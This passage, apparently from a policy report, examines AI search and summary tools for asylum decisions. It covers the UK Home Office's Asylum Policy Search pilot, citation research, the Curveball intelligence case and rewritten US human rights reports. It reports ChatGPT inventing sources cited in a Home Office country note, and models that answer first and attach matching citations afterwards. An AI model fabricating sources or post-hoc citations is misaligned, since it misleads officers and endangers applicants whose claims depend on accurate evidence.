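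When a citation supports a single fact, it matters little where the model got that fact, since the officer can read the report and rely on that. But a model that answers from its training data and then finds a matching report is searching for support for a conclusion already reached, which ACCORD forbids. It may pass over the NGO's report because the ministry's matches better. It may also generate the same answer next year, after the facts have changed, and cite whichever old report still agrees.

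### Whether readers check

A poor citation does less harm if somebody opens it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no overview. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three cited sources, so the 1% may be slightly too low.

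Most of those searches presumably had little at stake. An asylum officer has a professional duty to check sources and should do so more often. But even people asked to judge an answer's accuracy may not open its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students clicked on sources most often with ChatGPT, at a rate of about 12%, yet rated their satisfaction with most assistants above four out of five. Twelve students are too few for precise estimates.

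Links can also raise trust just by being there. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 4,927 US adults saw answers to the same nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Only some of the AI answers had references, which were accurate for some participants and broken, invalid or made up for others. References raised trust on average, and whether they were valid made no detectable difference.

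The effect was statistically significant for a question about civilian oversight of the police but not for one about immigration and jobs. References also led people to click more and spend longer on the results, so they encouraged some checking as well as unearned trust. Highlighting the model's uncertain statements lowered trust, even when the display also marked its confident ones.

Evidence is mixed on whether people choosing between two AI answers favour the one with better citations. In *Search Arena* (2025), users of a public comparison site preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. But users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges preferred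 fewer but more varied citations, and rated answers lower when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. Readers who know a subject may therefore be less swayed by bad citations, and asylum officers who specialise in a country might resemble the users of *SciArena* more than the general public.

Trust also differs from reliance, which is whether people act on an answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews an experiment in which source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. In another experiment, with 400 participants, warnings and similar measures sometimes made people rely less on AI but generally did not help them tell good advice from bad. A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" is therefore unlikely to protect the woman in the asylum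 case.

An officer with little time also has to choose which citations to open. If one of eight is unsound and the officer opens two at random, the chance of finding it is 25%. It would be better to start with the citations for the sentences on which the decision depends. In the example above, the officer would open the NGO's report to check whether police accept complaints, and would find both the missing qualifier and the statement that the unit had no staff.

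## AI search in asylum offices: the British tool and plans elsewhere

Since July 2025, all the officials who make first decisions on asylum claims in Britain have had access to Asylum Policy Search, a government tool that finds passages in the UK Home Office's own country documents and generates a summary. No other asylum authority seems to have published an evaluation of a comparable tool, so most of the evidence about such tools in daily use comes from Britain.

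### How Asylum Policy Search works

According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the tool has a chat interface and covers CPINs and the answers that the department's researchers write when officers send them questions about a country. Officers may not decide a claim from the summary alone and have to open the full document. A minister's written answer to Parliament, the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), mentions only CPINs, so it is unclear whether the tool still covers the researchers' answers.

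The department has said publicly only that it uses a large language model. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Open Rights Group is a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against the tool. WIRED has also reported on the model, but its article does not independently confirm the finding because it relied on documents obtained by Open Rights Group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

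If the tool runs on GPT-4o, the older experiments on that model are still relevant. Its answers changed with the language of the question in one test, and it relied too heavily on the retrieved passages in another. Asylum Policy Search uses a closed collection, so the results may not carry over, but somebody should test the tool for the same weaknesses.

OpenAI told WIRED that it would retire GPT-4 in January 2027. If that includes GPT-4o, the department will have to change models, and its evaluation will then describe a tool that officers no longer use.

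The Home Office has a second AI tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, which summarises transcripts of applicants' interviews. News reports often discuss the two tools together, so readers can easily attribute the errors of one to the other.

| | Asylum Policy Search | Asylum Case Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| What it summarises | Home Office country documents | The applicant's interview |
| Full rollout | July 2025 | April 2026 |
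| Pilot | October to December 2024 | May to June and September to October 2024 |
| Average time saved per case | 37 minutes | 23 minutes |
| References to the source | Yes, according to users | None in the pilot |
| Accuracy check in the pilot | None, apart from users' opinions | Specialists rejected 9% of summaries |
| Accuracy check since rollout | No results published | 45 of 203 summaries failed |

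The last figure, 22%, comes from Illingworth (2026), *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. It is the most alarming number in the debate, but it does not measure how often the search tool makes mistakes, because condensing a fifty-page interview is a different task from finding a paragraph in a country note.

### The pilot

In the pilot of Asylum Policy Search, 50 officers used the tool and 30 worked without it. They belonged to two decision-making units, which the department chose for their availability. The officers logged 270 cases with the tool and 214 without it. Afterwards, 39 of the 50 users answered a survey and ten gave interviews.

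Officers with the tool spent an average of 37 minutes less per case on country information than those without it, saving about 12 minutes before interviewing the applicant and 25 while writing the decision. Byline Times (2025) quotes the minister Angela Eagle as saying, on the day the evaluation came out, that the tool could cut search time by nearly half. If so, officers without it spent somewhat more than 74 minutes per case.

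Users judged that the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. Of the 39 survey respondents, 79% (about 31 people) were confident that it represented the CPIN accurately, 5% (two people) were not, and perhaps six people were undecided.

The time saving is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Officers recorded their own times, and the Home Office does not mention assigning them to the two groups at random or give a margin of error. It did check that both groups had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, so neither explains the difference.

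However, the users logged fewer cases each than the comparison group (5.4 against 7.1), whereas one would expect a tool that saves time to let them complete more. Perhaps some officers did not log every case, or spent more time on other work. But if officers chose which cases to log, the 37-minute figure could be too high or too low.

Only 54% of survey respondents said they would continue to use the tool, which is also odd given that it saved them over half an hour per case. Some saw no benefit over searching the notes directly. In the survey on the interview summary tool, 65% of respondents wanted to keep using it, although it saved less time and gave no references.

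More importantly, nobody tested the search itself. An officer can tell when an answer is vague or doesn't address the question, but only an officer who already knows the note can tell when the software has overlooked a paragraph. The 18% of queries with insufficient answers may have been safer, because those officers knew they had to keep looking. The survey question was similarly limited because it was about whether the tool represented the CPIN accurately, which the tool could do perfectly even when the CPIN was wrong or out of date.

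A direct test would have been inexpensive. The people who write the notes could have drawn up a hundred questions, marked the paragraphs that a good answer needed, and counted how many the tool found. The department did something similar for the other tool by having specialists check every interview summary before an officer saw it.

### Did decisions get worse?

The department's assessors also reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups and upheld a similar proportion in each. According to the evaluation, this suggests that the tool did not affect quality. The evaluation does not give the sample size or the proportions upheld.

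Even a review of every logged case could have missed a fairly large effect. Suppose about half of the decisions in each group were satisfactory. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be

1.96 × √(0.25/270 + 0.25/214) ≈ 0.09

or nine percentage points either way. With 50 decisions from each group, it would be about 20 points. The assumption of one half is realistic if "upheld" means "satisfactory". In *ICIBI's An inspection of asylum casework (2026)*, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office, calculated that 51% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to March 2025. Another 42% had the right outcome but serious faults. If the assessors upheld every decision with the right outcome, the margin would be smaller, at about five points for all logged cases.

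The department's quality scores are doubtful. The pilot's assessors used a system called Calibre. For the year to October 2025, the inspector calculated from Calibre records that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office calculated 62%, and the inspector could not reconcile the two figures. Assessors would also struggle to notice that an answer had left out an NGO's report if they checked the decision against the same country note. The pilot therefore provides some evidence that the tool did not severely harm the quality of decisions, but very little about smaller effects.

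### Faster searching or less reading

The department's main safeguard against bad summaries is the rule that officers must open the full document. The rule's value depends on how officers then use the document, which the evaluation did not measure. An officer could comply and save time either by using the summary to find the right page and reading it carefully, or by glancing at the document and copying the summary's conclusion.

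*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, Open Rights Group's legal opinion on both tools, argues that officers would save hardly any time if they had to read all the source material to check each summary. The lawyers therefore suspect that officers rely on the summaries. The argument is strong for interview transcripts, which an officer has to read in full anyway, but weaker for a search tool. Much of the 74 minutes presumably went on looking for the relevant passage, and an officer can save that time without skipping anything important.

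Critics and the department also disagree about what the rule requires. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament, Alsherif and Deen (2026) write that officers have no duty to verify the tools' output against the original material. Both descriptions could be right, because officers could be required to open a document without being required to check the summary against it.

The evaluators asked about over-reliance in ten interviews and concluded that it was not happening. But people who rely too much on a tool may not know it, or may not want to tell their employer. Studies of other AI search tools have found that people open few of the cited sources. The Home Office could find out whether its officers are different by recording which pages they open after reading a summary, and for how long.

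Working conditions make the question more pressing. In the inspector's summer 2025 survey of decision-makers, 86% of respondents disagreed that their targets were at the right level, and 84% said managers put quantity first. Officers who left had typically served about 11 months. The Home Office expects the tool to help new officers in particular, since they take longest to find country information, but they are also the least likely to notice when something is missing.

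### After the rollout

The inspector's report contains the only independent finding on how the search tool performs in use. By July 2025 the tool was in every decision-making unit that handles these claims, "but its effectiveness and reliability were varied". The report gives no figures or examples to explain this. Inspectors were examining asylum casework in general, not testing the tool, so their remark is a reason to investigate further but weak evidence of any particular fault.

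Of the 252 decision-makers who answered the survey's questions on AI, 95 had used Asylum Policy Search and 142 had used no AI tool. The survey closed on 7 August, shortly after the full rollout, so many more may have used it since. Open Rights Group seems to overstate the use of the two tools when it describes them as "being used by the Home Office in every asylum decision". "Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful", in *The Independent*, notes the lack of public data on how many decisions involve the tools.

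The survey also asked whether the AI tools people had used were accurate and relevant. Of those who did not choose "not applicable", 52% agreed, 15% disagreed and the rest were neutral. This is much less favourable than the pilot's 79% and 5%, but the two surveys are hard to compare. The inspector's question covered every AI tool, including chatbots that officers were not supposed to use, and at least 28 people rated the tools' accuracy although they had reported never using one.

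In the survey, 38 people, or 15%, reported using AI tools other than the department's two in interviews or decisions. Inspectors found evidence of inappropriate use of Copilot and ChatGPT in both interviews and decisions, though managers said they had dealt with these cases. Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, had arrived at about the same time as Asylum Policy Search, and managers blamed the timing for staff not knowing about the approved tool.

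This weakens the case for a closed collection as a safeguard, since limiting a tool to approved documents offers no protection when officers ask ChatGPT instead. In the pilot survey, 75% of respondents wanted improvements such as more sources. Officers who can't get an answer from the approved tool might be more tempted to use an unapproved one, but nobody has tested this.

### What ministers have disclosed

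Open Rights Group spent six months collecting information through eleven parliamentary questions, letters to ministers and freedom of information requests. It found no quality control of the text the search tool generates and no plan for an independent audit. It also found that applicants do not learn when officers have used the tool, and that the department has not listed it in the government's public register of algorithms.

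On 13 April 2026 the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that experts were still testing the search tool with the team that writes the country notes. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing had ceased, according to *EIN's Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Both statements may have been accurate at the time. But the department keeps updating the notes. It replaced the one on Bangladeshi politics in October 2026, for example, and a test that ended by August can't show whether the tool now retrieves the new version.

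Norris also gave no error rate for the search tool. When an MP asked about the accuracy of both tools, the Home Office gave the 9% figure for interview summaries but no comparable figure for searches. It may not have measured the search tool's error rate. Officers can report problems to an inbox, but these reports are a poor substitute for measurement because officers can only report omissions they notice.

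The public can't inspect the underlying data either. In *ICO's Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office) (2026)*, the information regulator accepted the department's refusal to release information about how it evaluated the pilots. The regulator is now investigating a separate refusal to explain how staff use the tools and what training they received. The department told Parliament that officers had comprehensive training before the search tool went live, but acknowledged having no standard operating procedure for the tool.

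A Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that AI tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. The spokesperson said the department monitors the tools regularly and has promised to publish updated evaluations. As for the public register, the department says that development began before registration became compulsory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. These replies address the criticism that a machine decides claims, but not the narrower criticism that nobody knows how often the search tool leaves out something important.

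Open Rights Group also disputes the time savings. It calculates that monthly asylum decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had grown by 29%. These figures are weak evidence against the search tool. WIRED reports that the number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June 2026, so officers may have had fewer cases to decide.

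The borders inspector may soon look more closely at the search tool. WIRED reports that the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics, though the inspectorate would not confirm what it is considering. The inspector's legal remit includes the content of the Home Office's country information, so a single inspection could cover both the tool and the documents it searches.

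### The legal opinion

In March 2026, Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned from Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. The three lawyers concluded that the department's use of the two tools is likely to be unlawful in several respects. No court has yet ruled on this.

The lawyers' argument rests partly on the AI Playbook, the government's guidance to departments. Under the Playbook, departments should, among other things, understand a tool's limits, check that it works, consider whether it is the right tool for the job and be open about using it. The lawyers argue that courts should take this guidance into account when they apply ordinary law. According to Alsherif and Deen, the Home Office later confirmed that it had not followed the Playbook's principles, and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The Playbook came out in February 2025, after the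 pilots but before the search tool's full rollout.

Under ordinary law, a public authority must make reasonable enquiries before making a decision. The lawyers think this duty is especially demanding here, and that the department risks breaching it if it doesn't assess and monitor the tools' accuracy. They also invoke Article 3, which requires a state to examine a claim of torture or inhuman treatment rigorously, and argue that an officer who misses important facts because of a poor summary would not have done so.

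The opinion quotes *Karanakaran*, a Court of Appeal case from 2000, in which Lord Justice Sedley said that asylum decision-makers must take everything material into account and give it "the weight, great or little, due to it". This requirement seems to be the strongest objection to an untested search tool. If the tool leaves out the NGO's report on the police unit, the officer gives it no weight, which is different from reading it and finding it unconvincing.

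Two of the other arguments fit the search tool less well. The lawyers assumed that the tool's answers, like the interview summaries, lack references to the source material, but users in the evaluation rated the references as well as the information, which suggests that the answers include them. The argument that applicants have a right to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data applies mainly to interview summaries, since a paragraph about police in a foreign capital is not data about the applicant.

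The lawyers also ask whether the department considered solutions without AI. The pilot compared the search tool with officers' existing methods, not with a better conventional search that listed the relevant paragraphs without generating text. Such a search might have saved much of the 37 minutes while avoiding errors in the summary. An EU authority that wanted to copy the idea would also find such a search easier to defend as merely preparatory under the EU's AI Act.

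### Searching one department's documents

Confining a tool to the Home Office's documents has advantages. An officer will not receive a page from a propaganda network or one with hidden instructions to the model. Specialists have selected and dated the sources, and the applicant's lawyer can read the published notes too. Officers used these notes before the tool existed, so it doesn't necessarily narrow their view of a country.

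An officer using the tool can find only the reports chosen for the Home Office's country note. Suppose the note on a claimant's country has a cut-off date in January. It describes a ministry's announcement of a police unit but can't include an NGO's finding from that spring that the unit had no staff. The tool retrieves the right paragraph, summarises it accurately and cites it. The officer then opens the full note, as the rule requires, and finds that the summary matches it. Every safeguard has worked, but the officer still doesn't know about the NGO's report.

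*Open Rights Group's Automating the Hostile Environment (2026)* objects that the tool produces "summaries of summaries" from notes that are slow to update, and that it amplifies their biases. The first point is largely right. If an NGO's report attributed a claim to one local group, the note might shorten the attribution and the model might then remove it. To trace the claim, the officer would have to go from the answer to the note, then to the NGO's report, then to the local group. The rule about opening documents covers only the first of these steps.

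The claim that the tool amplifies bias goes further than the evidence supports. A tool that searches only the department's notes passes on whatever bias they have, but it would amplify that bias only if the search or the model favoured some parts of a note over others. This could easily happen, because an officer who asks whether a group is generally at risk will use words much like those in the department's own assessment, whose paragraphs may then score higher than the evidence in the note. A tester could measure this by comparing the share of an answer that comes from the assessment with the assessment's share of the relevant text, but nobody outside the Home Office has the access needed to run this test.

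Whether the tool narrows an officer's research also depends on what the officer would otherwise have done. An officer who used to check ecoi.net after reading a CPIN might now stop at the summary, while one who never looked beyond the CPIN would lose nothing. The pilot measured the time officers spent on country policy information but not the number or variety of sources they consulted, which would have been a more useful measure of source selection.

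### Independent reviews of the notes

The tool's answers can be no more complete than the notes. Britain has an unusual way of checking the notes. An expert panel, the Independent Advisory Group on Country Information, commissions specialists to review selected notes, and the Home Office publishes a reply. The latest reviews, in *ICIBI's Inspection report on Home Office country of origin information (2026)*, cover Afghanistan and Colombia.

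*EIN's Home Office country information on Afghanistan and Colombia* explains why the panel chose Afghanistan. The share of Afghan applicants who received a positive first decision had fallen from 98% in the year to March 2024 to 44% a year later, and the fall appeared to coincide with new CPINs. This timing indicates how many people an error in a note could affect, though it doesn't prove that the notes caused the fall.

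The reviewer, Kauthar Menhal, thought well of the research and called the notes on Afghanistan comprehensive and objective, but she criticised the department's reluctance to use older sources. Where little independent information gets out, she argued, a lack of new evidence does not mean that problems documented earlier have gone away. A search tool would make this fault worse if it ranked newer passages higher, and it couldn't correct the fault if it searched only the notes.

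Menhal also found that some of the department's assessments did not reflect the level of danger in the evidence printed beside them. She wrote that in several cases the evidence indicated a well-founded fear of persecution. The Home Office called this "an over-generalised criticism" and pointed out that its assessments are outside the scope of the reviews. Members of the panel accepted this limit but repeated that reviewers should be able to challenge factual errors in the assessments. The search tool may well favour the assessments in a CPIN, which independent reviewers are not supposed to examine.

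Robert Karl, an academic who reviewed the notes on Colombia, found their sources generally good. But two footnotes in one note had links showing that someone had reached the source through ChatGPT. ChatGPT seemed to have invented three sources, including one of those two.

This is a serious problem for a tool that treats CPINs as its source of truth, because a closed collection keeps out invented sources only if the people who compile it keep them out. If Asylum Policy Search retrieved a passage that relied on one of the three, its summary could match the note perfectly, and an officer who opened the note would see an ordinary footnote. Only someone who tried to find the cited source would discover the mistake.

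The Home Office agreed that it should declare when it has used AI, but not that it should explain in detail how, since it doesn't publish its researchers' search terms either. The comparison is reasonable when a researcher uses a chatbot only to find pages and then reads them, but a chatbot can also make up a source, which an ordinary search engine doesn't do. A rule like the one requiring US intelligence analysts to describe an AI tool's contribution would suit country notes.

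Earlier reviews seem to have been reassuring. In its *Home Office's Response to a report on country of origin information, Turkey and Vietnam (2025)*, the department thanked the reviewers for their positive overall assessment and promised to make the changes they had asked for. The reviews suggest that the notes are mostly careful work with some important gaps. Each reviewer reads a selection of notes and comments on what stands out, so the reviews do not give an error rate and cannot support a claim that an AI tool is better or worse than the human researchers.

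The reviews could still help to test the tool. When a specialist lists sources that a note should have used, the panel could ask Asylum Policy Search about the same subjects and check whether its answers make the gap apparent. The inspectorate's web page, *ICIBI's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration*, shows that the panel sought reviewers for Syria and Bangladesh in mid-2026. Both countries have recently changed governments, so questions about them would be a good way to check for outdated answers.

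### What research units elsewhere want

Other countries' research units are still working out what they need. ACCORD's February 2026 needs assessment casts doubt on whether one design would suit every country. A tool like the British one would work where officers must use only their own unit's material, but where officers have to do their own research, it would leave out much of what they are supposed to read.

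The units can't wait for a perfect tool, since researchers and officials already use commercial ones. The Colombia note appears to contain the kind of invented content that ACCORD warned about, and the researchers who wrote the note missed it. The note also shows that material from open research can end up in a curated database.

In a 2025 paper for the UN refugee agency, Kanoulas proposed flagging old sources, which would be valuable to British officers if the tool could warn them that a note's evidence was nearly two years old. An asylum authority would also need to decide whether it can accept the variation between runs that Hallmann and colleagues describe, since officers handling two applicants from the same minority could get different answers.

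Needs assessments and expert papers of this kind are good evidence of how people work and what they would not tolerate. A researcher who has spent years on one country knows which mistakes would change a decision, which a software developer may not know. Researchers can also explain the rules a tool must follow, such as who may consult which sources.

They can't establish how often a tool makes those mistakes. Many units may fear an error that is rare, and if they have read the same articles about AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers also can't easily report omissions they never noticed. The people consulted also have their own interests, since a search tool could relieve them of tedious work or replace some of them. Applicants may care about different things, such as being told that an officer used the tool.

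The British pilot had the same weakness, although it took place in working asylum offices. Thirty-nine users reported how confident they were, but nobody checked whether their confidence was justified. The research units could avoid repeating this by testing for each problem they fear before they buy anything. If they worry about outdated sources, for example, they could write fifty questions about countries where the government has recently changed. Specialists who don't know which tool produced each answer could then mark whether it describes the old government or the new one.

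## Case records: Iraq's weapons, rewritten country reports and invented sources

Experiments and audits can show how often a tool mishandles its sources, but they rarely trace a single error through to a decision, as official inquiries and court records sometimes do.

### Curveball's mobile laboratories

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. Nearly all the evidence came from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum abroad. The CIA later concluded that he had made the story up. The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush set up to examine US intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, explained in 2005 how the story had spread.

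A foreign intelligence service interviewed Curveball but would not give US agencies direct access to him. It passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of US military intelligence that handled human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent other agencies almost 100 reports from Curveball.

Defense HUMINT did not try to check whether Curveball was telling the truth. One of its officials told the commission that it was just a "conduit" and that judging a source was the analysts' job. The analysts could check whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, and they thought it was. Finding out whether he had been where he said he was took different work, which each side left to the other. He claimed to have witnessed an accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers, but travel records later confirmed that he was not in Iraq at the time.

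Meanwhile, US officials described his claims with growing confidence:

| Date | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | US agencies, in a special report | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq has made biological agents, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | CIA weapons analysts | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | CIA director George Tenet, to senators | "We know" that Iraq has developed mobile production units |
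| October 2002 | US agencies, in a joint estimate | Iraq "has" biological weapons, with "high confidence" |

By October 2002, three other human sources, with one report each, seemed to support Curveball. The joint estimate attributed its claims about the laboratories to multiple sources, without making clear that Curveball had supplied about 100 of the 103 reports. It also described him as "credible", which apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, though most readers would have taken it to mean that he was reliable. Despite its faults, the Admiralty Code rates the reliability of a source separately from the plausibility of the account.

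The error also affected judgments about Iraq's chemical weapons. A CIA analyst told the commission that much of the agencies' confidence in those judgments had come from their confidence about Iraq's biological weapons.

### The lost warnings

Several people had doubts about Curveball early on. In May 2000 a Defense Department official working at the CIA met him and noticed that he seemed hung over and spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said he spoke none. In April 2002 a second foreign service wrote that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

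Satellite images also contradicted Curveball's account, showing a wall across the path he said the trailers used. Analysts discounted the images and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive anyone studying them. Once analysts had accepted that Iraq was good at hiding things, they could treat almost any failure to find the laboratories as evidence of how well Iraq had hidden them.

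A CIA division chief told the commission about a lunch in autumn 2002 with a representative of the service handling Curveball. The representative worried that Curveball was a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other good sources. In December one of his officers argued at a meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball, and an analyst argued just as strongly that he was reliable. The written summary played down the officer's doubts.

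On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in a speech to the UN Security Council. The commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had told Powell about the doubts. It could not establish exactly how far up the warnings had gone, because people remembered the conversations differently. Tenet and his deputy said nobody had told them Curveball might be a fabricator.

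The failure most relevant to software involved one of the three supporting sources, a man connected with an Iraqi exile group. Defense HUMINT issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognise the report as his, and the text did not always make that obvious. By July they were using the report again, and its contents reached both the joint estimate and Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to prepare the speech but did not realise that the information came from this man.

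The president's daily briefs had similar faults. According to the WMD Commission, they included information from a known fabricator and attributed claims to several sources when nearly everything came from one. A fault specific to the briefs was that if one senior reader kept asking about a subject, the answers could become further briefs, and their growing number made the subject look more important to everyone else.

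The CIA withdrew all of Curveball's reports in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion. CIA analysts who had argued that the agency should admit its mistake were forced out of their jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

### What the two inquiries concluded

The WMD Commission criticised Defense HUMINT for not checking Curveball and the CIA's managers for not passing on doubts about him. But it put most of the blame on the analysts' assumptions about Iraq, which led them to treat one man's unchecked story as enough for "high confidence". It also questioned whether the agencies should have drawn such a broad conclusion from a single source they had never had access to, even if nobody had raised doubts about him.

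British intelligence had received Curveball's claims through the same foreign service and could not question him until after the war. In July 2004, a British inquiry led by Lord Butler concluded that the reports of recent production were seriously flawed and that Britain no longer had grounds for believing that Iraq had held fresh stocks. The inquiry still considered it reasonable for British analysts to have mentioned the reports in 2002. This is compatible with the American findings, since an analyst can mention a doubtful report without basing a conclusion on it.

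The Butler inquiry also found an error in transmission. When British officers finally questioned Curveball, they learned that his laboratories would have produced a wet slurry, which does not keep as long as dried agent and would not have suited a stockpile. This detail had not reached them before the war. The whole story was probably false, but knowing this detail would have removed the main argument for stocks.

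A new informant had seemed to support Curveball in September 2002. He described mobile fermentation equipment, allegedly for making a protein used in animal feed. He was suspicious of its real purpose but did not connect it with biological warfare. The British government nevertheless told the public that recent intelligence confirmed the mobile facilities. In the terms used for AI citations, the informant's account only partially supported the government's claim.

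Britain and the United States agreed about the laboratories largely because both had heard about them from Curveball. US officials defending him in December 2002 noted that several foreign services had judged him credible too, but those services had much the same interview reports. Their agreement added little evidence for his claims unless they had another way to find out that he was lying.

### What a search tool would have done

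Suppose an analyst in October 2002 had asked an AI search tool whether Iraq had mobile laboratories. If the tool had picked ten reports at random from Curveball's 100 and the three others, there would have been about a 73% chance that all ten were Curveball's. Ranking by similarity could easily have raised that chance, since he had provided the most detail. The summary might have cited numerous reports describing the laboratories, which is roughly what the human analysts wrote.

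The tool would probably also have repeated the mistake with the fabricator, because a question about laboratories would match his report much better than the notice, which was about him. Defense HUMINT has since started reissuing such reports with the notice electronically attached. A search tool likewise needs to attach the notice to every passage it has cut from a withdrawn report. Even then, the experiments with observers' track records suggest that some models might give the warning very little weight.

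A well-designed tool could have exposed other errors. If it had grouped the reports by source, the analyst would have seen four people instead of 103 documents. The division chief, who could not imagine that the case rested on Curveball alone, might then have pressed his warning harder. The tool could also have placed the cautious wording of December 2000 beside the confident wording of October 2002 and listed the new sources that were supposed to explain the change. Directive 206, which came out of the failures over Iraq, now requires US analysts to describe a source's limits, but a comparison like this would show readers when later reports had stopped mentioning them.

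In 2005 the agencies still had no electronic way to find which finished papers had used a particular source, so correcting them all was difficult. An AI tool that saved the passages behind each answer could list the affected papers in seconds. This seems an advantage over the paper trail of 2002, as long as someone keeps the logs.

Better search would have done little to prevent the remaining failures. The warning at lunch was not written down at first. The CIA did not share its messages about Curveball's behaviour with analysts at other agencies, so those analysts' search tool would not have covered the messages. The analysts who explained away the wall already knew about it.

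### The State Department's rewritten reports

Curveball's reports deserved less trust than their readers gave them from the start. A source can also earn its reputation honestly and then change.

The law requires the US State Department to report to Congress every year on human rights in other countries. The department published its reports for 2024 on 12 August 2025, although they were due in February. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025) notes that these reports no longer have dedicated discussions of fair trials, privacy, freedom of assembly, freedom of movement or the right to take part in elections, among other subjects. Earlier editions covered these subjects, though the law did not explicitly require it.

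The US State Department's assessment of El Salvador changed sharply between its 2023 and 2024 human rights reports. The country's government has ruled under a "state of exception" since March 2022 and has arrested thousands of people suspected of gang links. The 2023 edition mentioned numerous credible reports of abuses there, according to JURIST's *US State Department scales back numerous human rights abuses in 2024 report* (2025). The El Salvador summary in the department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* contains the sentence "There were no credible reports of significant human rights abuses."

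The same summary states that the human rights situation had not changed significantly during the year, which makes it hard to see how both editions can be right. If that is true, either the earlier reports of abuse were not credible or similar reports should have appeared again.

The body of the chapter also fits poorly with its summary. It mentions several reports of unlawful killings by the government or its agents, and reports of enforced disappearances. A minister had said that 115 people had died in prison since the state of exception began. By mid-August 2024, the police had registered 53 complaints of mistreatment by officers and two of torture. The department may have thought these reports were not credible or the abuses were not significant, but the chapter does not explain the discrepancy.

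Israel is the other country that attracted most attention. Deccan Herald's *US State Department softens criticism of Trump partner countries* reports that the section on Israel was much shorter than the year before and did not mention the humanitarian crisis or the death toll in Gaza. *State Department softens criticism of some Trump partner countries* (Psaledakis and Pamuk, 2025) describes the language on Israel and El Salvador as dramatically softer.

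### Why the reports changed

In a note with the reports, the department wrote that it had "streamlined" them to make them easier to use, to follow the law more closely and to align them with the administration's executive orders. A senior official told ABC News that the new leadership had inherited a draft reflecting the previous administration's priorities (*State Department rolls out scaled-back Human Rights Report*, 2025).

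The previous administration had largely finished the reports before it left office, according to CBS News' *State Dept. human rights reports scale back criticism of El Salvador*. Unnamed officials told reporters that political appointees then altered the draft dramatically, as Deccan Herald also reports. If so, the embassies may have gathered much the same information as usual, and the problems were introduced during editing. This would explain why the El Salvador report still contains details that do not match its summary.

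Critics thought politics had decided the reports' contents. Human Rights Watch objected in *US Rights Report Mixes Facts, Deception, Political Spin* (2025) that the omissions weaken protection for asylum seekers. Amnesty International made a similar complaint, according to Axios' *State Department releases scaled-back human rights reports* (2025). Several members of Congress wrote to the secretary of state about the reports' integrity, while others praised how readable they were.

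The changes followed a pattern, but not perfectly. WBHM's *State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights* notes that Hungary's summary contains the same assurance as El Salvador's, and that extensive material on government corruption in Hungary was removed. CBS News found harsher assessments of Britain and Germany. But the department still described dire conditions in some countries that had agreed to take migrants deported from the United States, according to The Republic's *Trump administration calls out human rights records of some nations*. Those governments were helping the administration, so favouritism can't explain everything.

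In the Council on Foreign Relations' *New Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*, a former official who ran the department's human rights work in the 1980s calls the new reports generally honest but considers the El Salvador chapter a whitewash. He also thinks earlier editions had come to focus too much on Israel and on whichever rights an administration favoured. On this view, a shorter chapter on Israel could partly be a correction, which is a reasonable defence of its length but not of leaving out the death toll in Gaza.

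The next edition may change again. In November 2025 the department reportedly told embassies that the reports for 2025 should cover diversity policies, the prevalence of abortion, and gender-transition surgery among children, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law does not require these topics, so the instruction seems inconsistent with the department's explanation that it had cut other topics to keep closer to the law. It was unclear at the time whether the topics it had cut would return.

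### Trusting the name

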